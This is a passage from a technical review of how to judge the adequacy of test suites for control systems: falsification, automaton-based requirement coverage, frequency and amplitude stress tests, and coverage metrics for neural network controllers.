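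Dreossi and colleagues give a clear example of such a miss. They simplified the mode-selection logic of a real model and knew it would fail only when four of its inputs were above 90 and four others were below 10 at the same moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random values meet that condition once in a hundred million attempts. Their own search tool found no violation in 5,000 steps, and S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, found none in ten searches of 1,000 simulations each.

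In practice, people often guide the search. One benchmark in the annual ARCH-COMP competition concerns a fuel controller whose air-to-fuel ratio must settle after the throttle jumps between less than 8.8 and more than 40 degrees within 0.05 seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind the tool ATheNA studied each model and wrote hints for it by hand. For this requirement, the hint pushes the throttle up on both sides of its lowest setting, which produces the jump. The robustness value made up only 20% of what the search tried to minimise. It had no weight for two requirements on how long a car must stay in a gear, probably because a gear is either engaged or not, so the value gives little indication of how close a run came to failing.

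A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a suite is adequate. The lowest robustness value it found does not show which situations it tried or how many of its runs were vacuous. A tool can store every input, but somebody still has to work out what those inputs covered. Successful searches are also of limited use for judging adequacy, because tools typically stop at the first violation and so report at most one fault.

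Checking stored simulations has the same gap. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) uses a tool to compute a verdict and a robustness value for each of four requirements on recorded runs, but "with no guarantee of coverage over the full state space".

### Counting the parts of a requirement

In 2020, Bartocci and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the requirement itself the tests have exercised. They translate the STL formula into an automaton, a graph whose locations represent the requirement's current status. Each new sample of the signals triggers a transition to another location or back to the same one. Location coverage is the share of locations the tests have visited, and transition coverage is the share of transitions they have taken.

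Their small example has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. Whenever a is at least 4 for two samples in a row, one of the outputs must meet a threshold now or at the next sample. If b is zero or negative, c must be at least 4. If b is positive, d must be at least 6. The automaton has 14 transitions and five locations, which can be read as follows.

| Location | Meaning | Visited |
|---|---|---|
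| s0 | The last a was below 4, and no response is due | Yes |
| s1 | The last a was at least 4, and no response is due | Yes |
| s2 | c must reach 4 at the next sample | Yes |
| s3 | d must reach 6 at the next sample | No |
| s4 | The system has violated the requirement | No |

The system under test computes c = 2a + b and d = a + 10 − b. Two tests of three samples each produce these values:

| Test | a | b | c | d | Locations |
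|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 10, 8 | 11, 12, 11 | s0, s0, s1, s0 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 2, −8, 2 | 10, 0, 6 | 12, 22, 10 | s0, s1, s2, s0 |

In test 2, a is 4 twice, b is −8 and c is only 0, so the run moves to s2. At the last sample c is 6, just in time for the run to return to s0. Together, the tests visit three of the five locations (60%) and take five of the 14 transitions (36%).

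The unvisited locations suggest what to test next. Both tests pass, but the system is faulty. If the last b in test 2 is −8 instead of 2, c becomes −4, the deadline passes and the run enters s4. The automaton also shows that neither test covers a late response from d, where the system has a separate fault.

A tool can look for such tests automatically. It repeats these steps until it has visited every location or used up its simulations:

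1. It chooses an unvisited location as its target.
2. It computes a route through the automaton, preferring transitions that the tester can force with the inputs alone to those that also depend on the system's outputs.
3. For a forced transition, a solver supplies a suitable input. For the others, the tool simulates many inputs and searches for one to which the system responds in the desired way.
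4. If the search fails, the tool deletes that transition and computes another route.

On the faulty system, the tool reached all five locations in 133 simulations and found both faults. Bartocci and colleagues also ran it on a correct system with c = a and d = a + b + 2. This system always responds at once, so no response is ever outstanding, and the tool could reach only s0 and s1. The correct system therefore scored 40% and the faulty one 100%. The low score does show that the correct system responds faster than the requirement specifies, but a team with an 80% target could never reach it with this system. The tool also cannot prove that a location is unreachable, because its search may have failed.

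### The aircraft elevator experiments

The larger experiment used a model with 426 internal state variables to represent an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that tilt its nose up or down. After the pilot's command changes quickly and then levels off, the elevator must settle close to the commanded position within a set time. The automaton for this requirement has 241 locations because it has no clock and must track time with locations.

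Bartocci and colleagues first looked only for a violation. Their method found one in about two minutes, using 32 simulations. Falsification, which had to choose all 40 values of the input signal together, found none in 12,000 simulations over almost two and a half hours. A team that relied on falsification would have missed the fault in the model.

They then measured coverage.

| Method | Simulations | Locations visited | Location coverage |
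|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 12,000 | 10 of 241 | 4% |
| Route through the automaton | 12,986 | 110 of 241 | 46% |

The gap is large, but the evidence comes from one requirement on one model, and the falsification search used a general-purpose optimiser instead of a specialised tool. Nobody knows how many of the other 131 locations the elevator can reach. Bartocci and colleagues also did not seed any faults, so the comparison doesn't show whether a suite with 46% coverage finds more faults than one with 30%.

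### Steering by robustness and state coverage together

Dreossi and colleagues combine falsification with the tree-growing search of Dang and Nahhal, which aims for parts of the state space with too few visited states. Their tool, RRT-Rex, uses coverage to choose a target. It then takes several visited states near the target and continues from the one whose run so far has the lowest robustness value. If low robustness values have led the search to a dead end, the targets chosen for coverage direct it elsewhere.

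Most branches of the tree are too short to give a final robustness value. Suppose x must stay above 1 from the tenth to the twentieth second, and the simulation has reached the fifteenth. The smallest value of x − 1 so far is an upper limit on the final value, since later samples can only lower it. If it is negative, the run has failed and the tool can stop. In other cases the tool estimates the final value by assuming the signals stay at their current values. It uses this estimate only to guide the search, not to decide whether a run passed.

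Dreossi and colleagues compared RRT-Rex on two systems with S-TaLiRo, which works with complete runs and does not measure state coverage. One system was a fuel controller that had to keep an engine's air-fuel mixture close to its target. The other was an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, with more than 3,000 blocks. The times are averages over ten attempts.

| Requirement | RRT-Rex | S-TaLiRo |
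|---|---|---|
| Fuel: deviation never above 0.05 | Violation in 1,162 s | None in 5,737 s |
| Fuel: deviation at most 0.02 after settling | Violation in 1,658 s | None in 6,755 s |
| Fuel: average error at most 0.05 at the fiftieth second | None in 6,359 s | Violation in 929 s |
| Diesel: signal below 2 | Violation in 14 s | Violation in 35 s |
| Diesel: signal below 4 | Violation in 156 s | Violation in 46 s |
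| Diesel: signal below 6 | Violation in some attempts, 416 s | Violation in 204 s |

RRT-Rex did badly on the requirement about the fiftieth second because a partial run gives it almost no information about a single later moment. On the diesel model, the robustness value alone was enough to guide S-TaLiRo directly to the harder violations, and the extra exploration only added time. For the easiest violation, RRT-Rex could stop partway through a run, while S-TaLiRo had to simulate all 50 seconds. The limits of 2, 4 and 6 were much stricter than the real one, to limit the computation the experiment needed.

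Coverage thus helps when robustness is misleading and slows the search when robustness is a good guide. An engineer rarely knows in advance which will happen, and that is a reason to run both kinds of search. But Dreossi and colleagues compared the tools by the violations they found and the time they took, so their results do not show how much state coverage a team should require when neither tool finds a violation.

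### Do requirement-based scores find more faults?

The most direct evidence comes from *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models*, in which tests that covered signal features found more faults than output diversity or Simulink Design Verifier did. The paper scores a test suite by how widely it varies ten features of each internal signal, such as its mean, peak and highest momentary frequency. The tool divides a feature's range into N equal bins, and the feature's score is the largest N at which the tests fill at least 95% of the bins. The suite's score is the average over all features and signals. It has no upper limit, and adding a test never lowers it.

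One variant of the method covers every feature of every signal. A requirement-directed variant covers only the features that correlate strongly with the requirement's robustness value. The study seeded 219 faults and, as in property-based mutation testing, counted only those that violated a requirement.

Both variants also revealed more faults than three falsification tools. The feature-based suites revealed all ten faults that replaced one comparison with another, while the older methods revealed none of them. The directed variant more thoroughly covered the features that mattered to the requirement, but it did no better than the general one, so coverage closer to a requirement does not necessarily find more of its violations.

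The falsification result warrants some caution because the tools searched each faulty model separately and had to divide the total time among them. The elevator model had 78 faults and a budget of 20,000 seconds, so each search had only about four minutes. According to the study, a firm conclusion about falsification requires further work. The study did not test automaton-based coverage, so it remains an open question whether tests that visit more locations also find more faults.

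Another approach is to score the variety of violations. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language based on STL and searches for as many different ways as possible to break each one. Under the yellow-light rule, for example, a car that has reached the stop line should continue, and a car with enough room to stop should stop. One test made the driving software Apollo hesitate at the line until it crossed on red, and another made it rush through when it could have stopped. A search that ended at the first violation would have found only one of these faults. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. Like the score for varied crashes in fuzz testing, however, this score does not show whether the controller is good or the tests are weak when no violation turns up.

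### What the formulas leave out

Requirement coverage considers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. The oven's formula doesn't limit the temperature during the first two seconds after a jump, so the oven could overshoot to three times the reference and still satisfy the formula. The formula also permits a heater that switches between its limits a hundred times a second, as long as the temperature stays in the band. Complete coverage of this formula would not reveal either problem, so teams still need measures that do not depend on the requirements, such as state coverage or output diversity.

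Visiting a transition once also leaves most of its values untested. In the oven's formula, every jump of more than 1 counts as the same event. A jump to 1.5 covers that event and passes, but jumps above 1.82 fail. A downward jump covers it whether the integrator holds 1 or 60, so the suite could still miss windup. Engineers can combine the two kinds of coverage by requiring, for each event in a formula, several sizes of jump from several states.

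The score also depends on how the engineer wrote the formula. The condition J > 1 is equivalent to "the reference rises by more than 1 or falls by more than 1". If the automaton has one transition for J > 1, an upward jump covers it completely. If the engineer lists rises and falls separately and the translation keeps them apart, the same test covers only one of the two transitions. Only the longer version prompts anyone to test a falling reference, where windup appeared. Vacuity checks can have the same problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that, under one common definition, whether a formula counts as vacuous can depend on the syntax of the logic used to express it. Two teams can therefore compare requirement scores only if they used the same formulas and the same translation.

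Formulas may also be wrong. One participant in a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, who had a background in formal logic, had to express that a car's speed v goes above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays there for 20. The answer was

eventually_[0,30] ( v > 100 → always_[0,20] v > 100 )

No car can violate this. If v is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula is true. Otherwise, v is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, including the first 20, so the formula is also true. The correct version has "and" in place of the arrow. In an earlier study, 30 people from a university and from industry wrote requirements with a graphical tool. Of the 87 resulting formulas that were checked automatically, five were always true or could never be true, nine had redundant parts, and another five had parts that made no difference.

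Such checks do not show whether a sound formula expresses what the engineer meant. *STLts-Div* (Jouve-Genty, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates a varied set of signals that satisfy a formula, so that engineers can see what it permits. For the oven, such a set might well include the large overshoot in the first two seconds, which most engineers would notice at once on a plot.

Many companies have no STL formulas. Simulink users often write requirements in tables instead, according to *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026). Each row has a precondition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet when the precondition is true. A team with such a table can start by counting the tests in which each row's precondition was true. If the requirements are written in prose, an engineer has to work out by hand which event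 triggers each one and which recorded runs contain that event.

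## Covering frequencies, amplitudes and actuator limits

Whether the oven can reach a new reference within two seconds depends on how far the reference moves. A test suite may contain hundreds of changes that are all too small to approach the heater's limit, or all so far past it that they fail for the same reason. Engineers can place tests on both sides of such a limit by borrowing a method from control design, which describes a loop by its response to slow and fast inputs.

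### Slow and fast inputs

The basic input in this method is a sine wave, which rises and falls smoothly around a middle value. Its amplitude is the distance from the middle value to the peak. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz), or 2π times that number, in radians per second. Any recorded signal is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, called its components, which can be found with the Fourier transform. A reference that rises slowly for a minute consists mainly of low frequencies, while a sudden step also contains high ones.

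Sine waves are useful because control engineers usually design with a linear model of the plant. In a linear model, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of the separate responses. If the coefficients are constant and the loop is stable, a sine wave in the reference eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency in the output, though its amplitude and timing may differ. An engineer who knows how amplitude and timing change at every frequency can predict the response to any reference.

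If we treat the one-line oven controller as continuous, the temperature x follows dx/dt = −22x + 21r, where r is the reference. When the reference oscillates at ω radians per second, the temperature's amplitude is 21/√(22² + ω²) times the reference's. The last column below also accounts for the heater's limit of 2, which the linear model omits.

| Frequency | Share of the reference's amplitude that x reproduces | Largest reference amplitude without saturation |
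|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 95% | 1.5 |
| 10 rad/s | 87% | 0.23 |
| 36 rad/s | 50% | 0.11 |
| 100 rad/s | 21% | 0.10 |

The oven follows slow changes in the reference and filters out fast ones. The loop's bandwidth is the frequency that separates the two. If we define it as the frequency at which half the amplitude remains (textbooks usually use 71%), the oven's bandwidth is about 36 radians per second, or 5.7 Hz. This figure holds only for very small changes, because at that frequency the heater saturates once the reference's amplitude exceeds 0.11.

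### A vehicle that cannot keep up

Suppose a vehicle must follow a reference position that moves back and forth as a sine wave, and can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s². To follow an amplitude of A metres at ω radians per second, it needs a peak acceleration of

A × ω²

| Amplitude | Frequency | Acceleration needed | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 rad/s | 1 m/s² | Yes |
| 1 m | 2.24 rad/s | 5 m/s² | Just |
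| 1 m | 4 rad/s | 16 m/s² | No |
| 0.3 m | 4 rad/s | 4.8 m/s² | Yes |
| 6 m | 1 rad/s | 6 m/s² | No |

In the first and third tests, the requested position covers every value from −1 to 1 metre. Both tests therefore cover the same cells of a grid over position, although the third needs more than three times the available acceleration. A grid over requested position and speed would distinguish them, but it would not show which cells the vehicle cannot reach. On a plot of amplitude against frequency, the acceleration limit is a single curve, A = 5/ω², and an engineer can easily see whether a suite has tests on both sides of it.

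### Design assumptions and design scope

Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this picture into a test method. Their starting point is that control theory guarantees a loop's behaviour only under assumptions that the finished product may break. They list six:

- Separate control loops do not disturb each other.
- Mode changes do not affect the loops.
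- The detailed model of the physics is accurate.
- The system stays close enough to its normal operating point for a linear model to hold.
- The computer's number format is precise enough.
- Running the controller in discrete time steps makes no significant difference.

The oven with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds violated the last of these. Mandrioli and colleagues leave the last two to existing techniques for testing numerical and timing properties, and consider the accuracy of the physics too specific to each product for a general method. They focus on the linear model and argue that it should be tested before loop interactions and mode changes, since a loop that performs badly on its own is unlikely to do better when other loops disturb it.

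A broken assumption does not always matter. For example, a drone's motors may saturate briefly after a step in the desired altitude, and the drone may still arrive as planned. The design scope is the set of situations in which the assumptions either hold or fail without affecting the system's behaviour. Engineers can rely on the theory within this scope, although the code may still contain ordinary faults, but they can find out what happens outside it only by testing. The most informative tests lie near the boundary, where saturation starts to change the result.

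### Tests with a shape, an amplitude and a speed

Each test in the method is a repeating reference signal

r(t) = α × φ(γt)

where φ is a shape, such as a square or triangular wave, with a height of 1 and a period of 1 second. The number α stretches the shape vertically, and γ determines how fast it repeats. A square wave 3.5 metres high with a period of 5 seconds has α = 3.5 and γ = 0.2. Once the engineer has chosen a shape, two numbers describe the whole signal, whereas a description by control points needs one number for each point.

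To detect when a loop leaves its design scope, the method uses the fact that a linear loop adds no new frequencies. The degree of nonlinearity is

largest output component at a new frequency / largest input component

A frequency counts as new if the input has little or nothing there. In a simplified drone model whose only nonlinear feature is a thrust limit of 2 newtons, four square waves gave these results:

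| Height and period | Motors | Altitude | Degree of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m, 10 s | Do not saturate | Follows the reference | 0.05 |
| 0.6 m, 1 s | Do not saturate | Cannot keep up | 0.06 |
| 1.5 m, 10 s | Saturate after each step | Follows the reference | 0.01 |
| 3.5 m, 5 s | Saturate for longer | Swings in a triangular wave, up to 4.5 m | 0.16 |

The third test saturates the motors but stays within the design scope, and the fourth falls outside it. The differences between the first three values are numerical noise.

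The signal has to repeat several times because a short recording contains too few frequencies to reveal a new one. In one trial, an electric motor was clearly failing to follow its reference. The degree of nonlinearity was at most 0.10 after five periods and 0.50 after six, so a tester who stopped after five would have classified the run as normal.

A second measure shows how well the loop follows each component of the input. The degree of filtering at frequency f is

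1 − (output amplitude at f / input amplitude at f)

The measure is 0 if the loop reproduces the component perfectly and 1 if the component disappears. For the oven, it is 0.13 at 10 radians per second. The bandwidth is the frequency at which the measure reaches 0.5.

Mandrioli and colleagues expect three patterns across a set of tests. For a given shape, a larger or faster signal should give a higher degree of nonlinearity. Among tests that behave linearly, faster signals should show more filtering. The bandwidth should be the same for every shape. These patterns help when the exact correct output of a single test is unknown, because a test that breaks one is worth investigating.

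### Finding the boundary

The procedure has four steps.

1. The engineer chooses a frequency range, a maximum amplitude, the smallest difference in amplitude that matters, and a limit on the degree of nonlinearity. As a rule of thumb, the range extends from a tenth of the expected bandwidth to ten times it.
2. A tool runs sine waves at the lowest and highest frequencies. At each, it repeatedly halves the range of possible amplitudes to find where the nonlinearity reaches the limit. If the results at neighbouring frequencies differ too much, it adds a frequency between them.
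3. Below this boundary, the tool generates square, sawtooth, triangular and trapezoidal waves. It spaces their frequencies evenly and chooses mostly large amplitudes, close to the boundary.
4. It runs these tests, plots both measures, and looks for places where the nonlinearity starts to rise or an expected pattern fails.

For the vehicle at 4 radians per second, saturation would begin at an amplitude of 5/16, or about 0.31 metres. The search would probably stop at a somewhat higher amplitude, because very brief saturation hardly changes the output. The sine-wave boundary overstates the amplitude that the other shapes can reach before saturation, because each contains several frequencies that load the actuator at once.

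### Results for a drone, a motor and an aircraft

Mandrioli and colleagues applied the procedure to simulations of three systems: altitude control of the Crazyflie drone, position control of an electric motor, and altitude control of a light aircraft. They tested the motor in five configurations, one basic and four with an added complication, such as friction that grows with the square of the speed or play between gears.

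| System | Frequencies | Maximum amplitude | Tests | Measured bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.1 to 2 Hz | 6 m | 1,124 | 0.6 Hz |
| Motor, each configuration | 0.005 to 3 Hz | One full turn | 5,022 or 5,112 | 0.9 Hz, or 0.4 Hz with the speed-squared friction |
| Aircraft | 0.005 to 0.5 Hz | 750 m | 3,593 | 0.15 Hz |

The tests on these systems saturated the actuators for 0% to 95% of the running time, so they covered both extremes and the transition between them. The drone and aircraft tests took a few hours on a 2017 laptop, and each motor configuration took almost a day.

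The expected patterns usually held. One exception was that above 1 Hz, many tests had a low degree of nonlinearity even though the drone's motors were saturated almost all the time. The drone was too slow to respond to such fast changes, so the saturation had little effect on its altitude. The share of time in saturation is therefore a useful measure of what a test suite has exercised, but a high share does not by itself indicate a failure.

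Contrary to the first pattern, some large, slow signals caused more nonlinearity in the motor than faster ones did. The slow signals turned the shaft to the end of its sensor's range, and the controller could not bring it back. Faster signals did not give the motor time to turn that far. A test suite with only large, fast inputs, chosen because they seem hardest, would have missed the problem.

The degree of nonlinearity did not catch everything either. In some sawtooth tests, the simulated drone hit the ground, which restricted its movement without adding a new frequency. The measure therefore stayed low, although the bandwidth appeared lower than in the other tests. In theory, the degree of nonlinearity may also miss the effect of actuator limits in square-wave tests. An actuator with equal upper and lower limits tends to add components at three, five and seven times the input's frequency,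 and a square wave already contains those frequencies.

The researchers built the drone and motor models from the documentation of real systems, and MathWorks supplied the aircraft model. A replication report with the same title (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides the code, the recorded runs and instructions for reproducing the results. Others can use it to check the calculations, but it adds no new systems and is not an independent replication.

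### Using the frequency-amplitude plane as a coverage criterion

Mandrioli and colleagues propose a way to generate tests but leave a coverage or stopping rule to future work. An engineer could measure coverage by dividing the frequency and amplitude ranges into ten parts each and counting the cells that contain a test. With four input shapes, there would be 400 cells, compared with 10^10 for one reference signal with ten control points and ten levels at each. Adding a test could never lower the count, and the engineer could use the empty cells to choose which kind of input to try next.

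Control theory justifies using a small number of cells, because frequency and amplitude largely determine how much a reference demands of an actuator. But nobody has shown that filling more cells reveals more faults. The 2023 experiments measured whether the tests triggered saturation, friction and similar effects, but included no seeded software faults or comparison with random inputs.

Low frequencies also make the tests long. At 0.005 Hz, one period lasts 200 seconds, so the ten repetitions used for the aircraft take more than half an hour of flight.

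Raising the lowest test frequency can save time, but it can also remove important tests. The motor's expected bandwidth was about 1 Hz, so the rule of thumb would have started its tests at 0.1 Hz. The sensor problem grew worse as the frequency fell from 0.1 to 0.01 Hz. The team covered that region only because they were unsure of the bandwidth and chose a wider range. For the oven, the same rule gives a lowest frequency of 0.57 Hz. A square wave at that frequency holds each level for less than a second, and even ten repetitions between 1 and 3 would not cause enough windup to keep the heater at full power after the reference drops. The lowest frequency should therefore reflect how long users may hold a reference, as well as how fast the loop is.

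Frequency and amplitude also don't specify the signal's middle value. A reference that swings between 0 and 1 can have the same frequency and amplitude as one that swings between 2 and 3, but the oven can never rise above 2, so it cannot follow the second. An engineer can repeat the tests at several operating points, but this takes more runs.

A larger gap is that each test varies only one reference signal. When a drone tilts to move sideways, it loses some of its upward thrust, so a test that changes only the desired altitude cannot show whether the drone holds its height during a fast turn. The tests also leave out mode changes, which can suddenly alter the commands to the motors. A full score on this plane would not measure either case, so the suite needs separate tests for combinations of references and for switches between modes.

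Mandrioli and colleagues suggest treating tests outside the design scope as invalid inputs when checking requirements, since the system will fail those tests anyway. That is reasonable only if something prevents such inputs in use. A drone that meets an unexpected obstacle may receive the kind of sudden reference that its designers excluded. They also suggest a runtime check that reshapes such references or warns the user. This would address the problem, but the check would also need testing.

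### Requirements that apply only to sudden steps

An oracle that checks rise time, settling time and overshoot gives a vacuous verdict on triangular and trapezoidal waves. Engineers usually define these measures by the response to a sudden step, but the waves change the reference gradually.

In *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) measured how often this happens. For both the drone and the aircraft, they generated 200 inputs of each of four types and counted how many contained the step that the time-based requirements need.

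| Input | Drone | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden step | 100% | 89% |
| Random levels, each held constant | 97% | 100% |
| Straight lines between random points | 1% | 10% |
| Sloping and constant stretches in turn | 0% | 17% |

About half of the inputs therefore did not assess these requirements. Automatic test generators often use straight lines between random points, so a team could run a large suite and learn almost nothing about overshoot or settling time. Requirements on the steady-state error, however, applied to every input.

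Mandrioli and colleagues extend STL with conditions on the frequencies present in a short window of the signal. For example, an overshoot requirement can state that no sizeable component of the reference near the loop's bandwidth may grow by more than 10% in the output. These conditions applied to at least 99% of the inputs of each type.

But a requirement can apply to a run that is a poor test of it. To measure this, the researchers simulated systems whose overshoot, rise time and settling time they knew from theory. On inputs with sudden steps, the frequency-based overshoot formula detected 82% of the violations and the time-based one detected 70%. On gradual inputs, the frequency-based formula detected only 5%, because gentle changes rarely make a loop overshoot. For settling time, the time-based formula detected 93% of the violations on sudden steps, while the frequency-based one detected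 53%.

The time-based overshoot formula could probably do better than 70%. It accepts a run if any one step stays within the limit, even if the others exceed it. A stricter formula would check every step.

The frequency-based formulas have a clearer advantage on recordings with high-frequency noise, which changed 61% of the previously correct time-based verdicts on overshoot but only 2% of the frequency-based ones. When the noise was spread over all frequencies, both figures were about 60%.

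A team that adopts such formulas still needs inputs strong enough to cause the behaviour in question. To test for overshoot, it needs steps or other signals with large components near the bandwidth.

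## Testing controllers that contain neural networks

The frequency tests rely on the controller being nearly linear, but a neural network may not be. Engineers increasingly use neural networks in place of hand-written control laws, for example to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A network consists of units, or neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A training program chooses the weights, so no programmer writes the rules that the controller follows.

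### One input covers all the code

Three units are enough to control the oven. The input e is the difference between the reference and the temperature:

```
a = max(0, 21*e + 2)
b = max(0, 21*e - 2)
u = a - b - 2
```

This network reproduces the earlier controller with a gain of 21 and a heating command limited to between −2 and 2.

| Error e | a | b | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
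| 0.05 | 3.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 23 | 19 | 2 |

Any single input executes all three lines. Even if a coverage tool counts each "max" as a branch, the first and last rows are enough for 100% coverage. Larger networks repeat the same few operations thousands or millions of times, so they have hardly any more structure to cover.

Suppose training had produced weights of 210 instead of 21. The command for an error of 1 would still be 2, and the code coverage would be the same. With a sampling period of 0.01 seconds, the network with weights of 21 brings the oven smoothly to about 95% of the reference. The network with weights of 210 overcorrects at every reading, so its command keeps jumping between about 2 and about 0. It keeps the temperature within about 1% of the reference, but a real heater might fail if switched a hundred times a second.

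### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input executed all the code in most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold h for at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > h for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the test suite, N is the set of neurons, and φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n for input x. With a threshold of 0, a test with an error of 1 activates all three neurons of either oven network, so that test alone scores 100%. With a threshold of 20, it scores 33% on the good network and 67% on the one that overcorrects.

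Neuron coverage was meant to capture the rules a network has learned. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary tests would rarely include a clown's red nose, so they could miss an error on one. But neuron coverage doesn't require the two features to occur together, because a picture of an ordinary nose and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons.

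The DeepXplore tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one error, a steering network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The tool searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made similar networks disagree, so its success does not show how much coverage contributed.

### Importance and surprise

Some neurons affect the output much more than others. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, therefore start from the network's output and divide it among the neurons, working backwards one layer at a time. The share of neuron j, called its relevance, is

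R_j = Σ_k [ φ_j w_jk / (Σ_i φ_i w_ik + ε) ] R_k

where φ_j is the neuron's output, w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the oven network with an error of 0.05, b is 0, so a receives all the relevance.

The method adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the m most important neurons in one layer. It then groups each neuron's outputs into clusters of similar values and counts combinations of clusters:

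IDC(T) = combinations that occur in T / all combinations

If the clusters for a and b are "zero" and "positive", there are four combinations. An error of 1 covers only one of them, for a score of 25%. This is more informative than neuron coverage, because the engineer can see that no test has used the range where the heater is not saturated. However, b cannot be positive when a is zero, so no suite can score above 75%.

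The score also depends heavily on m. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the same test set scored 58.8% with six important neurons and 13.5% with ten. Using all 84 neurons in the layer of a related digit network, with two clusters each, would give about 2 × 10^25 combinations.

Gerasimou and colleagues tested whether the criterion is more sensitive to changes in the pixels that matter most to the network's decision. For a steering network with eight important neurons, the original images scored 7.8%. Adding copies with noise in random pixels raised the score to 10.0%, and adding copies with noise in the pixels most relevant to the steering decision raised it to 11.6%. The difference between the two kinds of noise is in the intended direction but small.

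Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how far an input is from what the network met in training. For an input x, let α(x) be the list of its neuron outputs, and let A contain the corresponding lists for the training data. One version of the measure is

surprise(x) = −log( (1/|A|) Σ_{a ∈ A} K(α(x) − a) )

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two lists are equal. The expression inside the logarithm estimates how densely the training examples lie around x. A density of 0.2 gives a surprise of 1.6, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Another version is for networks that classify inputs. It divides the distance from x to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to the nearest example of another class. Most controllers output a number instead of a class, so the density version suits them better.

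To score a suite, testers divide the range of surprise values into equal intervals and compute the share of intervals that contain a test. A good suite should include both familiar and increasingly unfamiliar inputs. But an unfamiliar input may be harmless, and the overcorrecting oven network fails on the most familiar inputs, those close to the reference.

### Evidence on finding faults

Researchers have mostly tested these measures on networks that classify images. Many studies substitute adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, for real faults. Gerasimou and colleagues added four kinds of adversarial images to a digit test set. Neuron coverage stayed at 75.3% for three of the four, although the added images made the network fail. The adversarial images raised the importance-driven score with six neurons from 47.0% to between 49.8% and 51.6%,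 while harmless noise raised it to 48.1%.

A score that rises when someone adds known failures may still be a poor guide to which of two suites contains more of them. Several studies have compared many suites directly:

- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 sets of 1,000 images for one network and scored them with a version of MC/DC adapted to neurons. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them. Five other structural measures also showed no more than a weak positive correlation.
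- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the number of faults that different subsets of tests revealed with their scores on neuron coverage, several refinements of it and both forms of surprise coverage. It concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs. It found little correlation, and in some cases a weak negative one. Robustness is different from the number of faults a suite reveals, but this result is also evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of quality.

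Some evidence supports using coverage to generate tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-driven generation is less effective than methods that use the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. However, retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found. The two approaches may therefore find different kinds of failure, and a team that used only gradient-based methods could miss some.

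Researchers continue to propose new criteria, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several from 2024. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven criteria on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage reflected the variety of the inputs in most of the 33 configurations tested, and using it to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial inputs by less than 5%. As of late 2026, activation coverage is a reasonable rough measure of input variety, but there is little reason to expect a suite with a higher score to find more faults. None of these comparisons tested a controller in a closed loop.

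### Errors that build up in the loop

A controller's errors can build up over time, so testing its commands one at a time can miss failures. An image classifier can be tested this way because each answer is right or wrong on its own. Suppose a neural network sends a car a command every tenth of a second and brakes 0.1 m/s² too weakly. One such error leaves the car only 0.01 m/s too fast, which is within any reasonable tolerance. After ten seconds of the same error, the car is 1 m/s too fast and 5 metres closer to the car ahead than it should be. By then the network may also be receiving distances and speeds that were rare in its training data, which can make its next commands worse.

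Feedback often corrects a slightly wrong command before it does any harm, so one such command does not prove that the system will fail. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* that there is usually no correct answer to compare a single command with. They instead judge the whole run by a signal temporal logic (STL) requirement, such as keeping at least 10 metres from the car ahead.

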